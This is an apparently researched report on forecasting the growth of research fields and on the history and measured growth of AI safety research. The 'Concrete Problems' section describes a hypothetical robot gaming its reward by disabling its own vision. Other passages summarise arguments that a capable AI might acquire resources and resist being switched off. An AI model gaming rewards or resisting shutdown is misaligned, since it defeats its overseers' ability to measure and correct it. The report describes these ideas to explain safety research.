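| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 33.9% | 50.3% | 25% | 29% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 30.7% | 45.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 31.0% | 42.9% | 22% | 30% |
| Civics | 4,473 | 155 | 19.7% | 29.7% | 13% | 22% |

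Six of the nine fields met the target on each map, but basic physics met it on only one map and infectious disease only on the other. This is unsurprising with so few cases. In basic physics, the method identified five of the ten communities that grew exceptionally, and it would have missed the target with four.

The method forecast growth in computing well on both maps. In computer vision and language, computing's largest group of growing communities, it identified 33 of the 43 growing communities, and about half of its forecasts of growth were correct. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, since much of its technical work would fall under computing. Fields whose papers attract the most citations from patents also tended to be the most predictable, but the team does not claim that one causes the other.

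Sustainability, which includes climate research, narrowly missed the target on both maps. On the first map, the method caught 61 of 134 growing communities, and catching six more would have met the target for recall. Civics, which covers politics, law, economics and management, did much worse, and four out of five warnings on the first map were wrong. Klavans and colleagues suggest that signals from popular media and the internet might give earlier warning of growth in these two fields.

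They did not test this idea, and it could easily produce false alarms. In 2022, for instance, nuclear war was in the news but private funding for nuclear security research was falling. Still, the weak results matter for research on risks, because much of it concerns policy, economics or the environment.

### Later refinements

The group next looked for better indicators, with funding from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) provides 81 indicators for 20,747 communities and records which of them grew exceptionally over the three years and over the four years after 2016. A later version of the method had 123 candidate indicators and used the best two for each of 26 fields. It also smoothed the indicators over time, giving recent years more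 weight and allowing for a trend.

These changes raised the accuracy score from 32.2 to 39.6. If this score is a CSI, and there were still three warnings for every two real cases, precision rose from about 41% to 47% and recall from about 61% to 71%. The gain may be partly luck. An average field has only about 800 communities, few of which grow exceptionally, so some of the 123 indicators will fit past data well by chance. Using the same indicators to forecast from a later year would show how much of the improvement lasts.

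Murdick and Klavans attribute most of the progress since FUSE to better maps, and less to better indicators. Their 2026 maps group papers that cite the same earlier work, using five years of papers at a time. They also switched from predicting exceptional growth to predicting citations per paper. They measure success by R², the share of the variation between communities that a model explains. It rose from 0.50 for a 2016 model to 0.73 for one based on papers from 2017 to 2021.

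To check whether the relationship was stable, Murdick and Klavans applied the equations from the 2021 map to the 2018 map and still got an R² of 0.60, compared with 0.67 for equations fitted to the 2018 map itself. That test ran backwards in time. They also ran a forward test on total citations, in which the equations kept at least 97% of their explanatory power, but totals are easier to predict because large communities usually stay large. They say their model is not precise enough to forecast individual breakthroughs. The model also doesn't show that growth forecasts have improved, since a community's papers can become more influential without becoming more numerous.

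Their maps also show communities breaking up, which is a problem for any growth forecast. In 2018 one community worked on image editing with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of AI models trained against each other. By 2021 it had split into successors that studied video repair, biometric security and other problems. The 2020 paper had put generative adversarial networks at the top of its list of AI topics expected to grow after 2018. If a community splits into four, its papers may multiply while the original cluster shrinks, so whether the forecast was right depends on how one redraws the clusters.

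### CSET's forecasts in use

CSET put the 2020 method into its public Map of Science. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe an early version in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They grouped papers from four databases, one of them Chinese, into 126,915 clusters, of which 55,975 had at least 20 papers in the previous year. They kept the 2020 weights unchanged but replaced one indicator, change in reference vitality, with the recency of the papers that cite a cluster. They ranked the clusters and issued forecasts for the top 2,000. They expected 161 of 600 AI clusters to grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023.

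Tests on three earlier periods gave an average CSI of 17%, well below FUSE's 25%. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the lower score to the combined databases, which lacked many citation links and so produced less distinct clusters. For AI clusters the average was 19%, but scores ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm starts from a random arrangement and produces a different set of AI clusters each time. A single test of such a method on one field could therefore greatly overstate or understate its accuracy.

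The method performed worse in CSET's experience than in these tests. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, a 2026 post from the CSET team that runs the map, puts the old model's precision at about 10%. The CSI of 17% in the earlier tests implied a precision of at least 17%, because the CSI is calculated like precision but with misses added to the denominator. The pandemic, which disrupted publishing, may explain part of the decline.

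It is unclear whether the old model's 10% precision was much better than chance. In the data for its replacement, just under 9% of clusters grew exceptionally. If the same base rate applied to the old forecasts, they were barely better than picking clusters at random. But the two sets of clusters may differ. The old model covered only clusters with at least 20 recent papers, whereas the newer data may include smaller ones, which pass the growth test more easily. CSET has also changed how it forms clusters. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* announced a switch from citations alone to citations combined with text similarity. Among the larger communities in the 2013 Scopus data, only 4.3% grew exceptionally, and against that base rate a precision of 10% would be more than twice as good as chance.

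Base rates in this area depend heavily on definitions. An earlier CSET analysis found 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, twelve times the 4,187 that its model predicted would do so next. That count used average growth over three years and did not require clusters to pass an earlier peak, so it would have included many that were only recovering from a decline. Without a base rate that uses the same definition, the 10% figure is a strong reason for caution about the old forecasts but does not prove them worthless.

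The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, past publication counts, document types and the number of countries its authors work in. CSET used forecast years from 2015 to 2022, training the network on 80% of the clusters and testing it on the other 20%. A network could be right 91% of the time by always predicting ordinary growth, so CSET repeated the rare cases of exceptional growth in the training set.

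The Emerging Technology Observatory reports "huge gains in predictive power" over the statistical model it used before, a probit model. However, users can no longer see from four weights why a cluster made the list. The test clusters also came from the same years as the training clusters, so the network could have done better in the test by learning what was peculiar to those years, such as the pandemic's effect on publishing. Training on forecasts up to 2018 and testing on later ones would have been closer to real use.

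Information from after the forecast date probably affected the test too. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset warns that the clusters are snapshots, that their contents can change when CSET generates new ones, and that users can't trace their history in the map. A cluster's 2016 position is therefore the position of a group that later papers helped to define. CSET's forecasts from data up to the end of 2025 do not have this problem, but they cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully score them before 2029.

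Language models may eventually help with such forecasts. The expected outcomes listed in CSET's *Project Atlas* include new methods that use language models to summarise research and predict its growth. This is still a plan and has not been tested on later data.

### What past papers cannot show

Forecasts based on publications are of little use for the smallest fields. When Klavans and colleagues included communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, neither of their maps reached a CSI of 25% in any year. Reactor risk assessment in 1970 and nuclear winter research in 1982 would both have been too small for the method. It can apply to a field only after the field has grown beyond a handful of people studying a danger, and a forecast would be most surprising before that point.

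Some communities do not yet exist when a forecast is made. Murdick and Klavans found nine communities working on language models and similar systems in their 2018 map and 92 in their 2024 map. One of the new communities applies large AI models to medical images. Nearly all its papers date from 2023 or 2024, so a 2020 ranking of existing communities could not have included it.

Forecasts are useful three to four years ahead. Forecasting less than two years ahead is difficult because papers take time to appear, and beyond about five years the communities change too much. Delays in the data also shorten this range. When CSET updates its map in July 2026 with data to the end of 2025, half of the first forecast year has already passed. A three-year forecast may help an agency plan its next round of grants, but it covers only a small part of the 18 years that the technologies Snodin studied typically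 took to become self-sustaining.

These models can't detect a change in funding until researchers start or stop publishing because of it. In early 2021, a grantee of the MacArthur Foundation could read that its main funder was leaving nuclear security, while the publication record still reflected grants from years before. Likewise, the accident at Three Mile Island would not have changed any statistic based on papers about reactor risk by the next day. Rahkovsky and colleagues collected the funders named in millions of papers, but used them to describe each agency's portfolio, not to forecast growth.

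Data on researchers might give earlier warning. Klavans and colleagues thought the biggest flaw in their study might be its indicators, and regretted that none could anticipate researchers joining or leaving a community in large numbers. The 2026 model includes the number of authors and the rate at which they leave, but uses them to predict citations.

The Map of Science leaves out papers available only in journals based in China, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. A community that published mainly in Chinese could therefore grow for years and barely appear on the map.

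### AI-written papers and the arXiv cap

The recent surge in AI-assisted papers has made publication data harder to use for forecasting. Submissions to arXiv in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, and on 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for using AI tools.

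According to The Insider, moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics and single pieces of work split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors submits many of the poor papers. A limit on submissions per person suits that problem, but it applies only to the person who uploads a paper. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

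Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. The cap may therefore have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell, especially as submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

Using publication share corrects a forecast for this inflation only if all fields inflate at the same rate. In the preprint study described earlier, scientists who adopted language models published up to 89% more papers. A community at its peak needs only a 26% rise in share to pass the growth test. If everyone in one community adopted the models and the rest of science did not, that community could pass the test without adding researchers or doing more research.

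Adoption seems to vary. The artificial intelligence section's share of arXiv submissions roughly tripled in the two years to September 2026, or about 75% growth a year. An AI topic that only kept pace with the section would far exceed the 8% threshold. Some of that growth surely reflects more research, but a count of papers cannot separate this from changes in adoption.

Theoretical physics had a much smaller increase. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) first reported that arXiv papers on high-energy theory had risen from 659 in January 2025 to 1,137 in January 2026. A reader pointed out that the search might be counting papers by the date of their latest revision. Counted by original submission date, papers rose from 544 to 617, an increase of 13% instead of 73%. Anyone measuring AI's effect on a field's output can make the same mistake.

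The inflation also affects the indicators, because a burst of AI-assisted papers makes a community look young and puts it at its peak, the two indicators with the largest weights in the 2020 formula. It inflates the measured outcome too, so a forecaster could correctly predict a rise in papers even though the number of researchers had stayed the same. CSET trained its network on forecasts from 2015 to 2022, whose three-year outcomes ended between 2018 and 2025. Most of the growth in that training data came before AI-assisted writing was common, while all three years of its current forecasts come after.

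## AI safety from 2000 to 2022

Publication data would have been little help in forecasting the growth of AI safety research during its first decade, when only a few people worked on it and much of their writing appeared online. They worried about machines that nobody knew how to build. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the field had experiments to run, large donors and several new organisations.

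### Two early warnings

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. Wiener argued that if people can't stop a machine in time, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good explained why machines could suddenly become much more capable. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even more capable one, which could do the same.

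Neither warning produced a research community. The computers of the 1960s were far too limited to test either idea, so researchers who agreed with the warnings had little to work on.

### Two small institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern research on alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Yudkowsky's work. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It ends up using everything it can reach as raw material, including people, because its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

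Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. According to *The misfit prodigy*, the money was a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, a writer on technology, donated to the university. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, had European Union funding, and staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg's figures for its main early backers add up to roughly £4 million between 2005 and 2016, or less than £400,000 a year across all its research topics.

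Stigma also kept the field small. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared their suspicion to how people react to a religious recruiter. Young scientists who took up the subject therefore risked their reputations, and the field had hardly any jobs for them.

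### A funder says no

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run GiveWell, set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought that the institute argued poorly for the importance of its work, that this work might increase the danger, and that its staff might not be suited to the task.

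Karnofsky also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. If a small gift had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people, it would save eight lives in expectation, which is excellent value. But nobody can check such a small probability, and a fundraiser can always raise the expected number of lives by counting future generations. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought this was his main disagreement with most of the institute's supporters.

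Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director at the time, later wrote the case studies of field growth for Coefficient Giving. In a comment that Karnofsky printed above the critique, Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or had not been clearly answered in writing. In 2012 AI safety looked rather like the two failures in his later study, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which had also sought public support first.

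Karnofsky and his colleagues changed their minds within three years, and in March 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell and is now Coefficient Giving, named risks from AI as a priority. Its leaders had also grown more favorable toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a post on how its views had changed, Open Philanthropy called the movement the closest thing it had to a natural peer group.

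### Three hundred applicants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which began as one chapter of a book about threats to humanity, became a bestseller. It argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought leading AI researchers together with people worried about the risks. FLI's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) announced that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

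FLI then issued what Open Philanthropy calls the first formal request for proposals in the field. Nearly 300 applicants competed for about $6 million. Open Philanthropy judged that this would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that 37 teams won about $7 million, an average of less than $200,000 each. Some grants were much smaller. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes one of $49,310, which mostly paid for a part-time researcher for a year.

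Hundreds of people applied within months of the first serious offer of funding, which suggests that a shortage of money had been holding the field back. The applicants were not necessarily committed to the subject, since academics often adapt their existing work to fit a new grant. Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimate had led it to expect. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks and was behind most of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork.

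### "Concrete Problems"

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated the worry in terms that machine-learning researchers could use. The lead author, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy to review the FLI applications the year before. The paper defines an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system whose designers had some other objective in mind. It illustrates five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

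| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office |

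Side effects show how the paper turned a general fear into something to test. Listing every object that the robot must not break is impossible, so a designer might penalise all change:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × d(s_t, s_0)

Here d measures how far the room's current state s_t is from its starting state s_0, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The flaw is that the robot now has a reason to undo changes made by anyone, for example by putting back a chair that a person moved. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how d is defined, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing.

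A student could try each of these versions in a simple simulation without believing anything about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues contrast their approach with that of MIRI and FHI, which had not focused much on modern machine learning. They also suggest that the problems had received so little study because the experiments had to wait for better AI. Side effects are much more likely in a complex environment, and only a fairly sophisticated system can find a dangerous way to cheat.

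*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly gave existing work a new name and purpose, since safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature. The field could therefore recruit researchers from neighbouring fields, as graphene research did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later examined whether the categories were adequate, comparing three of the five problems with real uses of AI and looking for difficulties that the original framework had missed.

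### Company teams and larger grants

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so the subject had already reached AI companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had spoken at FHI's first AI conference in 2011. DeepMind gave its researchers more time and resources for alignment than a university could, according to the publication Transformer. By 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety researchers, who together published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour. The method was a direct attempt at scalable oversight, and companies later used versions of it to train chatbots.

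University institutes found it harder to expand. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the institute's main early backers had provided in over a decade. FHI grew to about 40 staff, but much of the money went unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process hires and froze hiring in 2020. Sandberg says one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The university closed FHI in April 2024.

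### The organisations of 2021 and 2022

FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape this bureaucracy. It was one of several groups that started or became independent in the two years before ChatGPT:

| Organisation | Start | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, an AI company | 2021 | Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Chris Olah |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI |
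| Redwood Research | 2021 | Founders included Buck Shlegeris, formerly of MIRI |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2021 | FHI's governance team |
| MATS, a training programme | 2021 | Stanford students |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Founders included Adam Gleave, from a Berkeley AI safety centre |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Founders included Dan Hendrycks, from Berkeley |

Amodei, Olah and Christiano all co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and most of the other founders came from institutions that had worked on AI safety for years. ChatGPT can't have caused this wave of new groups, although it may have helped them grow.

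The delay between hearing about the problem and founding an organisation could be long. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a student who received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety research, began that research part-time in 2022 with a grant, attended MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. An observer in 2016 could have counted the book's sales but could not have known how many organisations its readers would start.

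### How the community recruited

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022 and published their account in 2024. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The Princeton CITP abstract lists four activities that sustained it: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their central claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other.

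Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* explains part of how the AI safety community grew. Newcomers read the same few books and blogs. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked problems by how important, solvable and neglected they were, and its job board directed people to work on AI risk. Forecasts could make the problem seem urgent, and prizes could attract outsiders. In early 2022, for example, the Alignment Research Center offered cash for ideas on how to make an AI system report what it knows.

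A survey by Coefficient Giving supports the part about careers. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). No prize or forecasting project was among the common answers, though forecasts may have influenced careers indirectly. The results also fit Frickel and Gross's proposition that movements need places where members can meet recruits. For example, one student expected to spend three days helping at a Redwood training course, stayed six weeks and later became an intern there.

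The survey can't show what these people would have done otherwise, and it left out anyone who attended a university group and lost interest. The funder was also evaluating its own grants, and 60% of respondents named something it had paid for.

Members of the community largely accept this description of their methods, but see the methods as an achievement. Sandberg lists field-building among FHI's aims, and the grantmaker wants much more of it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, defended publishing without peer review, telling Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for AI. FHI's researchers did publish at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety was real science. Some members interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) criticised the community for too little independent thought and for neglecting policy.

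Ahmed's paper appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in print. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and she values some of their technical work. Her sharper complaint is that the field's leading figures never have to say what would be lost, such as money and careers, if they were wrong. It is fair to ask this of any field that studies a danger before it arrives. But how a belief spread is weak evidence about whether it is true, since people can learn of a real danger from a student club.

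### Methods, money and capable systems

A shortage of money most visibly limited the field in 2015, a year before "Concrete Problems" was published, when there were more good proposals than grants. But funding doesn't fully explain the earlier stagnation. In 2012 GiveWell had considered the leading organisation and found its case unconvincing, so the field was poorly funded partly because of the state of its work. After 2018, FHI had more money than its university would let it spend.

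"Concrete Problems" provided methods, but it depended on advances in AI. A researcher in 2000 could have written down the penalty for side effects, but would have had few learning systems on which to test it and learn from its failures. Better systems also made the danger easier to believe in. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write fluent text on almost any subject, and the founding wave began the following year.

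More capable AI is the best explanation for why the field grew when it did, because the experiments were impossible without it. But other things changed too. Students recruited since 2015 were finishing their degrees, and donors had more to give. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried opened a large fund for such work, which collapsed with his exchange that November. Because all this happened within a few years, the history of one field isn't enough to separate the causes. The donors probably had more influence on where the work happened. Without them, much of it might have stayed inside the few companies building the systems.

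## AI safety since late 2022: how fast it has grown

AI safety has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but estimates of its doubling time differ almost fivefold. The number of technical staff at dedicated organisations has doubled about every 3.6 years. The number of papers on AI safety, broadly defined, has doubled about every 2.5 years, while the number of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences that meet a narrower definition has doubled about every nine months. These figures count different things over different periods, and none is obviously wrong.

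### Staff at dedicated organisations

Organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. That is growth of 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. Technical research staff doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose fivefold, from 100 to 500.

These estimates come from public lists with 115 entries. The compiler found the organisations with the help of an AI research tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Fitting a curve to the technical list from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year, which corresponds to the slower doubling time of 3.6 years.

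That curve probably understates the growth. The list has only one staff figure for each organisation, so the curve seems to include each organisation's present staff from the year it started. Anthropic's 40 listed safety researchers, for instance, would all appear in 2021, the year it opened. Later hiring at existing organisations would then have no effect on the curve.

An academic objected that the lists miss many people who do safety research at universities, in China or in ordinary AI teams without describing their group as an AI safety organisation. The compiler agreed that the lists only count people at organisations described that way, and so only approximate the size of the field. The lists also contain some overcounting. A researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 listed staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI, and the compiler offered to lower the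 estimate. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and with 40.

Another reader thought the curves were starting to level off in 2025. The compiler replied that the year was not over, so some new organisations were still missing. That can explain only part of the slowdown, because the technical list has 15 organisations that started in 2024 and five from the first nine months of 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an online history based on a table of 323 dated events, has a similar drop, from 24 foundings in 2024 to seven in 2025. New organisations often take a year or two to become visible, so it is too early to call 2024 a peak.

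### Papers in a broad sense

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Annual output rose by 312% over this period, to 4.12 times its 2018 level. This is equivalent to five years of steady growth at about 33% a year, with output doubling every 2.4 years.

The total is so large because the definition is broad. Under the rules in ETO's *How we define AI safety*, a paper on how well an image recognition system handles noisy pictures would normally qualify. ETO's staff trained their classifier with keyword rules, keeping those that were right at least 74% of the time on test articles.

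Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that some people in AI safety have criticised the wider use of the term, while others have praised it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that the AI model Claude classified with confidence as being about AI safety. This narrower search found about 3,000 papers, a fifteenth of ETO's total, although the two counts cover different periods. It misses researchers who don't cite the usual papers, as well as work that appears only on blogs.

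Research on AI safety has also grown faster than AI research as a whole. It grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, while all AI research grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. AI safety's share of AI research therefore nearly doubled in five years (4.15 / 2.21 = 1.88), a rise of 13% a year. ETO nevertheless gave the share as about 2% in two successive editions. Each figure is a rounded average over six years, and the two periods overlap by five years, so even a rapid rise would hardly show.

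According to ETO's current figures by country, AI safety research output grew between 2019 and 2024 by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Of the ten countries with the most articles, all but the United States at least doubled their output. The United States' 11,829 articles are 21% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and puts them at about a tenth of all AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so AI safety's share would now be closer to 3%.

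Combining the new figures with the old ones would be risky. In the previous edition, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The new total for American authors is lower, even though the new edition replaces 2018 with a much busier year. This is probably because ETO improved its data on authors' employers between the two editions.

### Papers at the leading conferences

The nine-month doubling time comes from a classification of the 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified it as AI safety, ethics, reliability or general AI research. It put 48 papers from 2022 and 744 from 2025 in the safety class, a 15.5-fold rise in three years.

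Part of this growth came from the conferences, which accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. The share of papers about safety rose 6.3-fold, from 1.0% to 6.1%, doubling about every 14 months. Multiplying the two increases gives the 15.5-fold total. AI conferences had already been expanding for years before 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five of them in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, growth of about 26% a year, although one of the five did not meet in 2014.

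*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports very similar results from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The table shows them alongside the count from the three conferences and the number of safety papers on arXiv. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* takes the arXiv number from a single combined search so that no paper is counted twice.

| Year | Three conferences | Share | Silva, ten conferences | Share | *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, arXiv |
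|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% | – |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | – | – | 351 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | – | – | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% | 3,813 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS (2026) has scheduled its workshops for 11 to 13 December. It accepted 5,286 conference papers in 2025. If it accepts as many in 2026 and 8.3% are about safety, it will add about 440 safety papers, for a total of roughly 1,440. That would be almost twice the 2025 figure, so the doubling time would have lengthened from nine months to about a year.

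The agreement between the two conference counts is weaker confirmation than it seems. They cover some of the same conferences, use nearly the same four classes and very similar subfields, and both rely on DeepSeek models. A quirk in the definitions or the models could affect both counts in the same way.

Silva tested the labels against a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a main purpose of the paper or a side note, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One author then read the papers on which the models disagreed about this, and sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. These checks make a large error in the trend unlikely, but the exact counts remain uncertain.

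Conference papers also cover only part of the field. In Silva's data, three subjects account for 72% of safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 papers were about deceptive models, ways to control untrustworthy ones, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Research on these topics often appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts, which the count leaves out. The count is therefore a better measure of how far AI researchers have taken up safety than of how much research there is on catastrophic risks.

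### Why the counts disagree

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their definition of AI safety includes discrimination, hate speech and false information. They found about 600 AI safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. That share rose by a third, while the share under the narrow definition rose 6.3-fold over the same period. The conferences are similar, so most of the difference must come from the definition.

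| Count | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, fitted curve | 2010–25 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| ETO, broad definition | 2018–23 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| All staff at listed organisations | 2022–25 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard, keywords | 2022–25 | about 50% | 1.7 years |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, arXiv | 2022–25 | 107% | 11 months |
| Three conferences, narrow definition | 2022–25 | 149% | 9 months |

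The different periods explain a little of the gap, because ETO's series stops in 2023, before the biggest jump at the conferences. But from 2019 to 2023 the narrow conference count was already growing by 83% a year, two and a half times as fast as ETO's.

Measured growth is fast under narrow definitions partly because of what they count as safety. Under Silva's rules, an attack on a language model belongs to safety, but an attack on an image classifier belongs to reliability. A researcher who has studied such attacks for ten years and switched from images to language models in 2023 therefore counts as a new safety researcher. Many people made that switch. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 900 papers on generative AI in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025, when such papers made up half of all those at the conferences they studied. If generative AI papers rose tenfold and narrowly defined safety papers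 rose 15.5-fold, then safety papers grew only about one and a half times as much as generative AI papers.

Some of what looks like growth in safety research may also be ordinary product development. Training on human preferences, for example, is now a standard step in making a chatbot. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 arXiv papers on this and related techniques in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Silva counted such work as safety only if safety was at least as important to the paper as its other aims. The rule is sensible, but the classifier was given only abstracts, and researchers have an incentive to stress safety there once the subject is popular.

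A simpler explanation for the gap between staff and papers is that most of the new papers come from outside the dedicated organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three main conferences had a verified link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The check probably misses about a tenth of such links, far too few to change the conclusion. A list of dedicated organisations doesn't cover the people who wrote the other 804 papers unless they also work at one.

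Many of these authors may not stay in the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from 2020 to 2025. Of the 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, 1,233, or 13%, had more than one paper. The field was growing so fast that many of the others had probably published their first paper too recently to have written a second. The size of the field could be put at 9,634 authors or about 600 technical staff, depending on how much time a person must spend on safety to be counted.

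### Dating the bends

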